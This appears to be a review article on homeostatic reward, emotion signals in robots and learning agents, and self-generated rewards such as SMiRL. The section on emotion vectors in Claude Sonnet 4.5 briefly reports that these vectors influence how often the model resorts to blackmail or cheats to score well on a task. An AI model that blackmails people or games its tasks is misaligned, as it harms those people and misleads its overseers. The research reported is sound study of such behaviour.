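The task also required little planning ahead. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.5, because the single learner performed best with it. At that setting, a reward ten moves away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one, so neither agent seriously planned trips between the corners.

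The same four researchers extended the comparison to a variety of environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Modular agents again explored without being made to and coped better when the environment changed. They also kept their variables stable as the number of needs grew. The researchers attribute this to the exploration and to more efficient representation, since each network has to learn about only one need.

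Modules have their own weakness, because each network learns the value of a move as if it would also choose every later move. The water network may give a high value to a step towards the food, based on the agent turning back immediately afterwards, while the food network's value is based on the agent staying there. Adding the two values combines the rewards of both plans, although the agent can't follow both. Dulberg and colleagues recognise that simple addition may not be the best way to coordinate modules, and suggest training another learner to adjust each module's weight.

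### Whether needs can be added up

Both designs add needs together, and some researchers doubt that needs can be added. If food and water each count from 0 to 10 with equal weight, an agent with 10 of one and none of the other scores the same as an agent with 5 of each, even though the first agent is about to die. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, therefore distinguishes between keeping one variable near its target and balancing several objectives against each other. Dulberg and colleagues also say that a fixed formula is unsuitable when the relative importance of the objectives is unknown or changes, and that it is unclear whether the brain uses a common currency.

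The squared drive handles the simplest version of the problem. With set points of 10, the agent that has no water has a drive of 100 and the agent with 5 of each has a drive of 50, so balance is better. But squaring only increases the penalty for a severe shortage, and a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh it.

The same difficulty affects a recent general proposal. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, sets out how artificial agents could use interoception, the sensing of their own internal state. Each internal variable has a preferred range, which is closer to the physiologists' idea of homeostasis than a single set point is. Deviations from the range add up to an internal cost, and the agent's reward is

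r = r_task − λc

where r_task is the reward for the job it is doing, c is the internal cost, and λ sets how much the cost matters. Candia-Rivera suggests that success at the task then may not be able to compensate for a breakdown of internal stability. A subtraction does not guarantee this. If the task pays 10 and the weighted internal cost is 8, the agent comes out 2 ahead and should carry on damaging itself. The guarantee needs something stronger, such as a penalty larger than anything the task could pay, or a rule that discards any action expected to push a variable out of its range.

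An agent has only one body and can't walk left and right at the same time, so something has to rank its available actions, however many separate values go into the ranking. This is the usual reply to critics of adding needs together, and Dulberg and colleagues make the point themselves. But the ranking doesn't have to be a weighted sum. An agent could always choose the action that leaves its worst need least bad, which ranks every action without letting plenty of food make up for a lack of water. The critics' objection therefore applies to fixed exchange rates between needs, but not to the requirement for a final decision.

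Any such ranking can reverse abruptly. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that in a model of optimal foraging, changing a set point can cause a sudden switch between kinds of behaviour, although the environment stays the same. When two plans are almost equally good, a small change in what the body requires is enough to change which one is better.

### From tables to neural networks

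Neural networks made the many combinations of position and need easier to handle, because what a network learns about one situation carries over to similar ones. Designers could then try homeostatic rewards in worlds with images and moving bodies.

*Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) replaced the random search in Ashby's homeostat with reinforcement learning and restated the aim as maximising the probability of surviving many steps. The probability of surviving a hundred steps is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one. At 99 per cent per step it is about 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent about 90 per cent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the kind of quantity reinforcement learning is designed to maximise.

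Earlier researchers had built agents that had to survive, including Doya and Uchibe's Cyber Rodents, robots that recharged by touching battery packs. According to *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016), almost all of these studies used hand-crafted rewards, which did not guarantee that an agent maximising them would survive. That paper instead derived its reward from the survival probability. Yoshida's later agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable using a single reward formula. Some received observations as lists of numbers and others as images, and all chose from a small set of actions.

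A reward based on survival resembles a reward based on drive, because the designer still has to specify how the risk of death depends on the internal state, and that curve plays the same role as the drive. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues cite an argument that the usual drive functions have the properties expected of such curves.

### Bodies that learn to walk

In 2021, Yoshida et al. extended homeostatic rewards to continuous motor control, where an agent must steer a body by its joints, a harder task than choosing between left and right. Their agents received information about the outside world, the position of the body and the internal state. CTCS-HRRL notes that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour in this work, which makes sense because such a reward is the same for a full animal as for a starving one. The same four researchers continued this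 line in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (Neural Networks, 2024), where some agents also received images. Whole-body movement appeared as a side effect of regulation, since an animal that needs food has to get to it.

In a related study, *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) simulated a four-legged animal with eight joints in a walled arena. The animal needed to keep its levels of two imaginary nutrients, red and blue, near a set point of 0. The arena contained ten food balls of each colour, and eating a ball raised the matching nutrient by 0.1. Both levels fell slowly and constantly, and the animal died if a level went below −1 or above +1. If it started at its set points and ate nothing, it would die after about five and a half minutes.

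Twenty times a second, a neural network received 69 numbers and set the torque at each joint. Of these inputs, 27 described the animal's posture and movement, 40 gave the distances to the nearest balls in different directions, and two gave the nutrient levels. The main part of the reward was 100 times the fall in drive, which was the sum of the squared deviations of the nutrient levels from their set points. Eating a red ball therefore added 5 to the reward when the red nutrient was 0.3 below its set point, but subtracted 1 when it was already at the set point.

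The network learned by proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method that makes successful actions more likely but limits how much each update can change the network. Training took up to 150 million decisions, or about 87 days of simulated time. No part of the reward was for walking or approaching food. To make training easier, the researchers added small penalties for tilting the body and using torque, so homeostasis was not quite the only influence on the animal's movements.

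Biologists have studied how locusts and other animals compromise when their only food has the wrong balance of nutrients, so that they must eat too much of one or too little of another. Suppose the target is 10 units each of two nutrients, red and blue, and the food has twice as much red as blue. An animal that gets as close as possible to the target stops at 12 red and 6 blue. One that makes the excess equal to the shortage stops at about 13.3 and 6.7. One that cares only about blue stops at 20 and 10.

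Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three patterns by changing the simulated metabolism while keeping the reward the same. For example, the equal compromise appeared when a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other. They then kept the metabolism fixed and varied the weights in the drive. With equal weights, the animals stayed close to the target overall. As the weight on blue rose to 16 times that on red, they came to resemble animals that ignore red. In the simple example above, the 16-to-1 weighting moves the stopping point from 12 and 6 to 18 and 9. As with the bonus for tasty food, intake alone is not enough to tell whether the cause is the animal's metabolism or its priorities.

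These results have two weaknesses. The averages include only animals that survived the 8,000-step test, and on some diets with unequal weights too few survived for the researchers to report a result. The animals also stopped learning before the tests began. In training, blue balls contained blue nutrient, but in the tests every ball contained the same mixture. When the mixture was mostly red, animals short of blue kept collecting blue balls and took in far too much red.

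A larger test of the same reward uses Crafter, a survival game for learning agents. The player's character has to deal with hunger, thirst and fatigue. The game's own reward is mainly for unlocking achievements, which include eating and drinking, with small additions or deductions when the character gains or loses health. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* describes agents that learned Crafter with a reward based on keeping the character's body in balance. They learned to find food, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters. This is good evidence that a few bodily needs can lead to skills several steps removed from eating. But all of these skills help the character survive, and a homeostatic agent would get no reward for an achievement that met no need, even indirectly.

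### Needs that never stop changing

In Keramati and Gutkin's original theory, the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reaches its set point could stay there indefinitely by doing nothing. Laurencon and colleagues removed this assumption by letting the internal state drift continuously, whether or not the agent acts.

Continuous time also requires a different way of learning. If an agent makes a decision every thousandth of a second, a single decision hardly affects what happens later, and the values of all its actions become almost equal. Standard methods that compare action values then become unreliable. The continuous-time agent instead estimates J, the discounted total of all its future drive. On the best path J satisfies

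−ln(γ) J = d + rate of change of J

where d is the present drive. If the drive stays at 2 forever and γ is 0.9, for instance, J does not change and must be about 19. One neural network learns to predict how each action will change the agent's body and surroundings, and another learns J by reducing the mismatch between the two sides of the equation. The agent picks the action for which the right-hand side is smallest.

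CTCS-HRRL tested its agent in a square room with two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. The agent's inputs were its surroundings and its deviations from the set points, and it could walk, run, eat, sleep or go to a resource. It also had two kinds of fatigue, which were not part of the drive but restricted its actions. Above certain thresholds, muscle fatigue prevented running and then walking, and sleep fatigue left sleep as the only option. At first the agent wandered about while its resources ran down. After 6,000 iterations it was beginning to hold the first resource near its set point, and after 8,000 it was approaching the set point of the second. By 14,000 its behaviour had stabilised, and it walked directly between the two resources.

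The experiment shows that the method can work, but not that it works better than other methods, because the researchers didn't compare the agent with any other learner. They also deliberately left out the usual techniques for speeding up learning. One of the available actions was already "go to the resource", so this agent had less to learn about movement than the four-legged animal did.

### Physical robots

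Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi applied homeostatic reward to a physical robot in *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis* (2024). The review by Yoshida and colleagues cites this work as evidence that the approach can operate in the real world. Robots have internal variables that affect whether they can keep working. Electric motors, for example, heat up under heavy loads, and if they get too hot, a protective circuit may shut them down and end the task.

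Engineers can keep a robot from overheating without making temperature the source of its motivation. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) added motor temperatures to the inputs of a walking controller and changed the reward to discourage overheating. They tested the controller on a real four-legged Unitree robot. The robot's task was to walk, and temperature limited how it did so, whereas the simulated animals walked only because they needed food. The engineers' approach is probably more useful for a machine with a job to do, and it leaves the machine's purpose entirely to its designers.

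### What designers still decide

Homeostatic agents compute their own rewards, but people make many of the decisions behind the computation and also decide what happens when an agent fails.

| Agent | Set points | Other choices by the designers | When a need goes unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dulberg and colleagues: grid world | 5 for all four variables | Rate of depletion, how to combine the modules | The run continues |
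| Yoshida and colleagues: four-legged animal | 0 for both nutrients | Penalties for posture and torque, fatal limits | The animal dies and a new life begins |
| CTCS-HRRL: continuous time | 1 and 2 | Fatigue thresholds, list of actions | The level falls below zero and the run continues |

A body can't contain a negative amount of food, and a real animal would have died long before that point. The continuous-time agent could survive this state and learn from it. The four-legged animal could die, but it started its next life with both nutrients close to their set points and kept everything it had learned. Something similar happens across generations through evolution, although an individual animal can't learn from its own death.

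Death also affects which reward formula is safe to use. Suppose the agent receives a penalty equal to its drive at every step. With γ at 0.9, living forever at a drive of 1 brings a total penalty of 10, while dying immediately brings no further penalty, so an agent with no prospect of recovery does best to die. A reward for the change in drive removes this incentive, because an agent at a constant drive of 1 gets no further reward whether it lives or dies. Dying is still better if the drive would otherwise rise from 1 to 2 and stay there, since living on brings a reward of −1 and dying brings 0, so the designer may need to add a penalty for death. The two formulas favour the same behaviour if the agent lives forever, but they can disagree if it may die.

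Another problem is that most of these agents learn in one long training period, after which their habits are fixed, like those of the animals that kept eating blue balls. Yoshida (2025) proposes giving the agent a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of recent inputs. Because the reward is a function of the internal state, an agent that senses its internal state over time has implicit information about its rewards. It could in principle notice that blue balls no longer help and change its behaviour without further training.

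Candia-Rivera's framework sets a stricter test for such agents. A battery gauge counts as interoception only if its reading affects what the machine does. The agent must also estimate its internal state and keep that state within bounds when something disturbs it. It must adjust its learning, exploration or decisions to its uncertainty, and change its subgoals when its internal state deviates.

The agents described here pass only part of this test. Most of them receive exact readings of their internal variables, so they don't have to estimate them. Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent kept three variables stable after a severe disturbance to the fourth, but its random exploration followed a schedule that ignored uncertainty. Candia-Rivera suggests linking exploration to the internal state instead, in one of two opposite ways. An agent that is failing to meet its needs could stick to what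 it knows, or it could search more widely because what it knows has stopped working. Animals do both, and the framework leaves the choice to the designer.

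## Emotion signals computed from needs

Candia-Rivera's suggestion that needs should control how much an agent explores has a long history in robotics. Designers often place a quantity between needs and behaviour and call it an emotion. This emotion signal is a number that the program computes from its needs, or from changes in them, and uses to alter its learning or actions. The term does not imply that the program feels anything.

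*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) reviews 52 papers on emotion in learning agents and sorts them by where the emotion comes from. Some agents compute it from their needs. Others compute it from an appraisal of the situation, such as how new it is, and others from their rewards and value estimates. A few connect a sensor directly to an emotion, so that a collision, for example, always produces frustration.

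### Named emotions and a single score

In the late 1990s, Gadanho and Hallam linked each of a learning robot's emotions to particular internal variables. The robot's hunger rose while it found no resources, its pain when it hit something, its restlessness when it made no progress, and its temperature when it used its motors heavily. According to Moerland and colleagues, the program derived happiness from falling hunger or frequent movement, sadness from low energy, fear from collisions, and anger from restlessness. Collisions caused less fear when the robot was hungry or restless, which presumably made a hungry robot more likely to risk them.

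The other way is to combine all the needs into one well-being score:

W = K − ( θ₁|h₁\* − h₁| + θ₂|h₂\* − h₂| + … )

K is a constant, each θ is the weight of one need, and the part in brackets is a weighted drive. Salichs and Malfaz treated a rise in W as happiness and a fall as unhappiness.

Suppose a robot has an energy level of 4 and a body condition of 8, both with a set point of 10. With weights of 1 and K at 20, its well-being W is 20 − (6 + 2) = 12. Recharging by 3 units raises W to 15, so the robot's happiness is 3. If it instead hits a wall and loses 3 units of body condition, W falls to 9 and its unhappiness is 3. Losing 3 units of energy would lower W by the same amount. With named emotions, the collision would produce fear and the low battery would produce sadness, so the program could respond to them differently.

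Happiness in this example equals the reduction in drive. Recharging lowers the drive from 8 to 5, a reduction of 3, and K cancels out whenever the program subtracts one value of W from the next. An agent that uses happiness as its reward is therefore doing homeostatic reinforcement learning.

Named emotions keep more detail than W, but the internal state already contains that detail. An agent that receives its energy and body condition as inputs could learn to treat collisions and low batteries differently without a variable called fear. The labels may still speed up learning, because they give the agent the combinations of needs that the designer thinks are important. Designers disagree about those combinations, though. Gadanho and Hallam's robot was angry when it was restless, whereas one by Goerke was angry when it was hungry, far from home and full of energy.

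### Hedonic value

Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013), in *Hedonic Value*, proposed a reward that does differ from drive reduction. They wanted an agent's pleasure in a meal to depend on its needs and on how often it came across useful objects. For a single need, their formula becomes:

r = (d_before − d_after) / [ (1 + λ) d_after ]

Here λ measures how often the agent meets objects. It was 0.9 in the richest environment and 0.1 in the poorest, so the same improvement is worth about 1.7 times as much in the poorest. (The article's text describes much larger factors, which do not follow from the formula.)

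Dividing by the remaining drive gives the agent more pleasure from the same meal when it is less hungry. Leaving λ aside, a meal that lowers the drive from 0.8 to 0.6 earns 0.33, while one that lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2 earns 1. Yet the article begins from the observation that an empty stomach makes eating more pleasant. The squared drive reproduces this observation, giving 0.28 for the first meal and 0.12 for the second.

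The formula also lets the agent collect reward by repeatedly moving away from the set point and back toward it. Eating that lowers the drive from 0.4 to 0.2 earns 1, while getting hungry enough to raise it back to 0.4 loses only 0.5, so each cycle yields a net reward of 0.5. If reward were simply the reduction in drive, the gain and loss would cancel. The agent probably had little opportunity to exploit this in the experiments, because each run ended once it had met its needs.

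The simulated agents had to manage nutrition, stamina and restlessness by eating, resting and interacting with objects. After learning, they took an average of 11 actions to meet all their needs when every object could serve any need, 18 when objects were more specialised, and 26 when each object served only one need and objects were rare. The agents' choices usually matched their most urgent need where resources were plentiful, but where resources were scarce they mostly took whatever the nearest object offered. Cos and colleagues compared environments, not reward formulas, so these results do not show whether hedonic value works better than drive reduction.

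### Needs and information

The Soviet physiologist Pavel Simonov suggested in the 1960s that emotion depends on information as well as need. In its simplest form, Simonov's formula is:

E = −N(Iₙ − Iₐ)

N is the strength of the need, Iₙ is the information required to meet it, and Iₐ is the information available. For example, a robot might be 6 units short of energy, with its charger in one of eight rooms. Finding the right room takes 3 bits of information, since each bit halves the number of possibilities. With no information about the charger's location, the robot has an emotion of −6 × 3 = −18. If it learns that the charger is in one of two rooms, it has 2 of the 3 bits and its emotion improves to −6. Once it has all 3 bits, its emotion is 0.

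The robot's energy stayed constant, so drive reduction would give it no reward. Simonov's formula therefore accounts for the prospect of meeting a need, which drive reduction does not. But the formula would also give an emotion of 0 for a robot with a nearly flat battery that knew exactly where the charger was and could not reach it. An agent needs more than information to meet a need, and outside simple examples it is often unclear how to measure information.

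A reinforcement learner measures its prospects by the value of its current state. When a robot that learns this way discovers where the charger is, that value rises and produces a positive prediction error before the robot has gained any energy. Several designers in the review by Moerland and colleagues equate positive errors with happiness and negative ones with unhappiness. Moerland's own agents also derive hope and fear from errors they anticipate when they simulate what might happen next.

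Simonov's formula still has one advantage over an average value, which is 5 for both a certain 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The formula includes missing information, so it can distinguish the two cases. Some active inference agents likewise treat affect as uncertainty about their needs.

### What a signal can change

An emotion signal can affect nearly every part of a learning program. It can add to the reward, and it can also become part of the state. When the social robot Maggie was afraid, its state contained fear in place of its strongest need, so it learned separate values for its actions in frightening situations.

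An emotion signal can also set the agent's learning parameters. Von Haugwitz and colleagues used 1 minus fear as the discount factor. At a fear of 0.1, the discount factor is 0.9 and a reward delayed by three moves keeps about 73 per cent of its value. At a fear of 0.8, the same reward keeps less than 1 per cent, so the agent chooses its actions almost entirely for their immediate reward. In the same design, surprise set the learning rate and anger set how randomly the agent chose its actions. Other programs bias the choice of action directly, for example by switching to a different behaviour when frustration is high.

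A modulator is a variable that changes how an agent thinks or acts, but not what it pursues. The PSI architecture uses several. An emotion signal is most likely to add something to drive reduction when it acts as a modulator, because a reward influences which actions an agent learns to repeat but does not normally determine how fast it learns or how long it sticks with a task.

One study provides some evidence that training can produce useful modulators without a designer choosing the emotions. Williams and colleagues trained two units to adjust a robot's navigation settings according to signals such as pain, progress and novelty. One unit became active when the robot was making progress without pain, and made it drive faster. The other responded to pain and novelty and had the opposite effect. The researchers named the units "happy" and "fear" only after training.

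Across the field, agents with emotion signals often earned more reward, learned faster or had fewer collisions than agents without them. However, Moerland and colleagues found no group that had reused another group's emotional test scenario, and many papers lacked the detail needed to repeat the work. In two well-known studies, the emotional agents also received an estimate of their distance from the goal, which the ordinary agents did not, and that estimate alone could explain an advantage.

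### A robot with a pleasure signal

A more careful test used a real humanoid robot, a Nao, that had to keep itself supplied with imaginary food and drink. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, gave it two deficits that grew steadily from 0 towards a fatal 100. Red and green balls on the walls of an arena served as food and drink, and each bite or sip lowered the matching deficit by 10. The robot did not learn. It compared two motivations and acted on the stronger:

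motivation = deficit + deficit × α × size of the ball in view

The parameter α sets how strongly the sight of a ball attracts the robot. In three versions, α was fixed at 0.1, 0.35 or 0.6. In a fourth, it was the level of a simulated pleasure hormone divided by 100. The hormone had a background level of 10. A first bite released about 16 units, and the excess over the background level halved every 3.3 seconds.

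Pleasure makes the robot persist with something that is going well. Suppose it has just taken a bite and is now 30 short of food and 35 short of drink, with a food ball of size 1 in view and no drink. With α at 0.1, its hunger motivation is 33, so it leaves to look for drink. With the hormone at 26, α is 0.26 and the motivation is 37.8, so it stays and eats more.

Each version had ten runs of up to six minutes in two arenas. In the easy arena, food and drink were both in plain view. In the hard one, they were in separate areas with a box between them. Discomfort is an average that ranges from 0, when both deficits are zero, to 100, when the robot is dead.

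| α | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, hard arena | Deaths in 10 runs, hard arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 |
| Fixed at 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 |
| Set by pleasure | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 |

No robot died in the easy arena. In both arenas, a constant α of 0.35 or 0.6 kept the robot more comfortable than the pleasure signal did. With only ten runs each, the difference between two deaths and five could be chance, but the table shows no evidence that the pleasure signal helped the robot survive.

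Lewis and Cañamero point out that they had not tuned the hormone, and that it still changed the robot's behaviour in a way no fixed setting could. Raising a fixed α makes the robot stay longer with a resource, but also makes it more easily distracted by resources it needs less. The pleasure signal increased persistence to about the level of the middle setting, while distraction stayed near that of the lowest, because the hormone was high only just after a meal. In effect, the hormone gave the robot a few seconds' memory of success, which the current drive does not contain.

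In a third experiment, food was plentiful and drink scarce. Four of ten robots died with the ordinary pleasure signal. Only one died when drinking released an extra burst of hormone, regardless of how thirsty the robot was, and three died when the extra pleasure came from eating. Average discomfort fell from 57.6 to 50.1 with extra pleasure from drinking and to 52.2 with extra pleasure from eating. The improvement from eating surprised the researchers, who attribute it to the robot eating for longer, becoming thirstier, and then drinking for longer too. Pleasure unrelated to need therefore helped somewhat, but it also meant the robot could come to like something that did it little good.

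### Stress, curiosity and confidence

*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (Tiwari, 2025) applies the idea of a modulator to learning itself by adding three signals to proximal policy optimisation, the method that trained the four-legged animal to collect food. Stress is a running average of outcomes that were worse than expected, and it raises the learning rate up to six times its normal level. Curiosity is a running average of the agent's errors in predicting what happens next. When it falls below a set point, the agent acts more randomly. Confidence is high when the agent's value estimates are steady, and it makes each update smaller.

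Tiwari calls the framework homeostatic because its signals have preferred levels, but none of them depends on energy, temperature or any other bodily variable. An agent could therefore be highly stressed even when all its physical needs are met.

Tiwari reports results averaged over five training runs. In one task, an agent balanced a pole on a cart, and after 500 attempts gravity roughly tripled and the pole's mass doubled. The agent with all three signals succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time and recovered within about 45 attempts. A standard agent succeeded 18.6 per cent of the time and never recovered. In a maze with a single reward, the agent with all three signals succeeded 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent for an agent with a novelty bonus and 12.4 per cent for the standard agent. Tiwari also describes a third task, in which the rewards for two keys are swapped,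 but gives no results for it.

The pole result is weaker evidence for emotion signals than it looks. The standard agent's learning rate had fallen to a thirtieth of its starting value by the time gravity changed, so it could barely learn. Stress raised the other agent's rate to about 180 times that level, then settled at around 4, which keeps the rate almost at its maximum. A standard agent with a constant, fairly high learning rate might have recovered just as well, but the paper does not include one. An agent without the stress signal failed the task, which shows that some increase in the learning rate was important, but not that it had to come from stress. The paper also reports that the agent with the novelty bonus took more than 800 attempts to recover, which is impossible because only 500 remained after the change.

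### Signals that explain an agent to people

An emotion signal can be useful even if it has no effect on the agent. People who teach robots often misjudge what the robot is learning. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) reviewed 816 earlier statements by people who had watched learning agents, and found that many took exploration or repeated failure to mean that the agent was not learning. They propose showing teachers a signal called Insight, the average absolute value of the agent's last five prediction errors.

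They tested it on a simulated cleaning robot in a grid of 64 cells. The robot was rewarded for cleaning dirt and reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. Insight peaked highest in roughly the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's performance visibly improved. Later it faded almost everywhere except near the vases. The robot had learned to avoid them, so it rarely returned to correct its estimates there, which still failed to predict each accident.

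The signal tracks learning that an observer would miss. Hilpert and colleagues have not yet tested it on people, so whether it would help a teacher is unknown. It ignores the sign of each error, so four errors of 0 and a fifth of either +1 or −1 give an Insight of 0.2. A teacher who saw only that number could not tell whether the surprise was pleasant or unpleasant.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a language-model agent that kept similar records. It ran for 23 days and stored "functional emotion readings" in one of ten logs that its operator could inspect. The deployment had only one agent and no version without the readings, so it cannot show whether they made the agent's behaviour easier to understand.

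### Emotion concepts without needs

Language models can also acquire emotion-like signals that no one designed. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They note that representing emotions can help a model predict human writing, because a desperate character in a story acts differently from a calm one.

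The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who felt that emotion. They recorded the network's activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them a direction in the network's activity for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, their activity changed when the researchers altered only the number of milligrams in a message about someone taking a painkiller.

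To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). The researchers then added a vector while the model read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile".

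This comparison is better controlled than most of the robot studies because the model and the questions stayed the same and only the vector changed. The model chose between written descriptions, but the researchers report that the vectors also influence its behavior, including how often it resorts to blackmail or cheats to score well on a task. They call these effects functional emotions and stress that these effects do not imply any subjective experience.

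These signals do not come from needs, since the method involves no internal variable with a set point and nothing in the model runs low when the "desperate" vector is active. The researchers also found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the network's activity. The vectors track the emotion relevant to the current passage, which may belong to the user or to a character in a story, although the model can use earlier text to keep track of who feels what. The Nao robot's hunger, by contrast, kept growing until it ate. Emotion-like signals can therefore shape an agent's preferences without homeostasis, provided the agent has learned from the writing of people who have needs.

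## Learning from signals the agent produces itself

Claude's emotion vectors came from text that people wrote, and the robots' emotion signals came from needs that a designer listed. Other researchers have tried to make agents less dependent on outside help by having them learn from signals they compute themselves, such as how good a situation has proved or how familiar it is. Someone still has to decide what such an agent starts with, and in some designs that decision largely determines what the agent learns.

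### Evaluating states without a reward

Bozinovski designed a neural network called the Crossbar Adaptive Array in 1981 and published it in 1982. It had to learn from consequences that came several actions later, without any reward from outside.

The network's memory is a table with a column for each situation and a row for each action. The entry w(a, s) records how good action a is in situation s. After acting, the network computes an evaluation v(s′) of the new situation from the entries in that situation's column, and adds it to the entry for the action it has just taken:

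w(a, s) ← w(a, s) + v(s′)

Bozinovski regarded v as the network's emotion about the consequence of its action, which could be desirable, undesirable or neutral.

The robot in the hall illustrates this if, for simplicity, a situation's evaluation v is the largest entry in its column. One entry in the charger's column starts at 1, and all other entries start at 0. On the first run, the doorway's evaluation is 0, so moving there from the hall changes nothing. Moving from the doorway to the charger then adds 1 to the entry for that move in the doorway's column. On the second run, the doorway's evaluation is 1, so moving there raises the hall's entry to 1 as well. Without any reward from the environment, the doorway has become what psychologists call a secondary reinforcer, something that gains value by leading to something good.

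The table has the same layout as the one in Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989 and deep Q-networks later extended. Q-learning adds a reward from the environment, discounts future reward and subtracts the old estimate. The simplified example leaves out the subtraction, so its entries keep growing. The doorway's entry is already 2 after the second run, so it no longer estimates how much reward lies ahead.

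In Bozinovski's design, a "genetic environment" supplies the starting values, including the charger's initial 1, much as evolution gives an animal its inborn likes and dislikes. If every entry started at 0, every evaluation would be 0 and the table would never change. The array therefore learns from a signal it generates itself, but only after a designer has set what counts as good. This learning is not self-supervised, because the array predicts no hidden data, and it is homeostatic only if the situation includes the battery level.

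### Rewarding the familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, dispensed with the initial list of good states. The name is short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. During each episode, meaning one run from start to finish, the agent earns more for states that resemble those it has already visited:

r(s) = log p(s)

Here p is a probability model that the agent fits to the states it has seen so far in the episode. The negative of this reward is the state's surprise.

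Berseth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that builds a shelter to escape changeable weather. Suppose there are eight equally common kinds of weather. A robot that stays outside earns about log(1/8), or −2.08, per step. Its first step into the shelter earns even less, because it has never seen the inside. But after 10 steps outside and 30 inside, three-quarters of its record is of the inside, so another step there earns log(0.75), or −0.29. An agent that looks far enough ahead will accept the low reward at first. Over a whole episode, maximising this reward amounts to minimising the entropy of the agent's states, a measure of how varied and unpredictable they are.

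The reward for a state changes as the record grows, so the agent's inputs must include a summary of the record and the number of steps so far. Homeostatic agents need their internal variables as inputs for the same reason.

The resemblance goes further if p is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The reward is then

log p(s) = −(s − μ)² / 2σ² − log σ + constant

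The first term is a squared drive whose set point is the agent's average state so far. With σ at 2, a state 4 units from the average lowers the reward by 2 units. The designer no longer has to choose a set point, but the resulting one may be unhealthy. If the agent's battery stays at 10 per cent for most of an episode, the set point will be close to 10 per cent, and recharging will at first reduce its reward.

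An agent rewarded for familiarity could earn that reward by staying in a dark room and doing nothing. Critics raise the same objection to active inference. The method therefore needs a world that becomes more disorderly unless the agent acts. In Tetris, for example, falling pieces fill the board unless the player clears rows.

Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable games were by comparing the entropy of a SMiRL agent with that of a random agent and a novelty-seeking agent. In the shooting game DefendTheLine, the SMiRL agent's entropy was 43.1 below the random agent's, while the novelty seeker's differed from the random agent's by only 0.3. Random play already produced about as much disorder as the game allowed, and reducing it took skill. In the Atari game Berzerk, where little happens unless the player acts, the SMiRL agent's entropy was only 2.9 below the random agent's, while the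 novelty seeker's was 17.2 above it. The researchers expect SMiRL to do poorly in such games, which include most of the Atari games they examined.

In the unstable games, the agents did well without any reward from the task. After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and did not die, matching an agent that had learned from the game's own penalty for dying. A nearly full board is unlike the boards that come before it, so clearing rows keeps the board similar to those the agent has already seen. Other agents learned to dodge fireballs. Simulated humanoids braced themselves at the edge of a cliff, jumped forward to stay on a moving treadmill, and kept their balance on a pedestal while objects hit them.

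These skills are useful, but the designers chose worlds in which the familiar states are also the safe ones. They acknowledge that the agent's behaviour depends strongly on what its observations include. If the observations leave out the fireballs, the agent has much less reason to dodge them. A designer can also restore a set point by filling the record with desired states before the episode begins. When Berseth and colleagues did this with pictures of Tetris boards, the agent arranged its blocks to match the pictures, forming a box or a checkerboard.

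SMiRL comes closer to self-supervision than the Crossbar Adaptive Array. Its probability model learns from unlabelled observations, and in some versions a second network first learned to compress and reconstruct each image. The agent also generates the reward itself. This reward can be added to an outside one, as r_task + αr_SMiRL, where α sets the weight of the SMiRL term. Adding it sped up learning in DefendTheLine and in a walking task, where it also reduced falls. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) simulated energy pricing and found that an α of about 0.12 worked best, with steadier energy use than under proximal policy optimisation alone. However, the extra term rewards steadiness, so the steadier use mainly confirms that the agent responded to it.

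### Curiosity, and limits on it

Curiosity rewards do the opposite, usually favoring observations that the agent predicts badly. Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two such rewards. One is based on errors in predicting the agent's next observation, and the other on errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, which tend to be large for unfamiliar observations.

Both did badly in the unstable tasks. In Tetris they led the agent to build ever more varied piles of blocks instead of clearing rows. The humanoids jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill, since there are many different ways to fall. The comparison favours SMiRL, because the researchers picked these tasks for their instability. In a maze where nothing moves, an agent that seeks novelty will explore, while one that avoids surprise can stay where it is.

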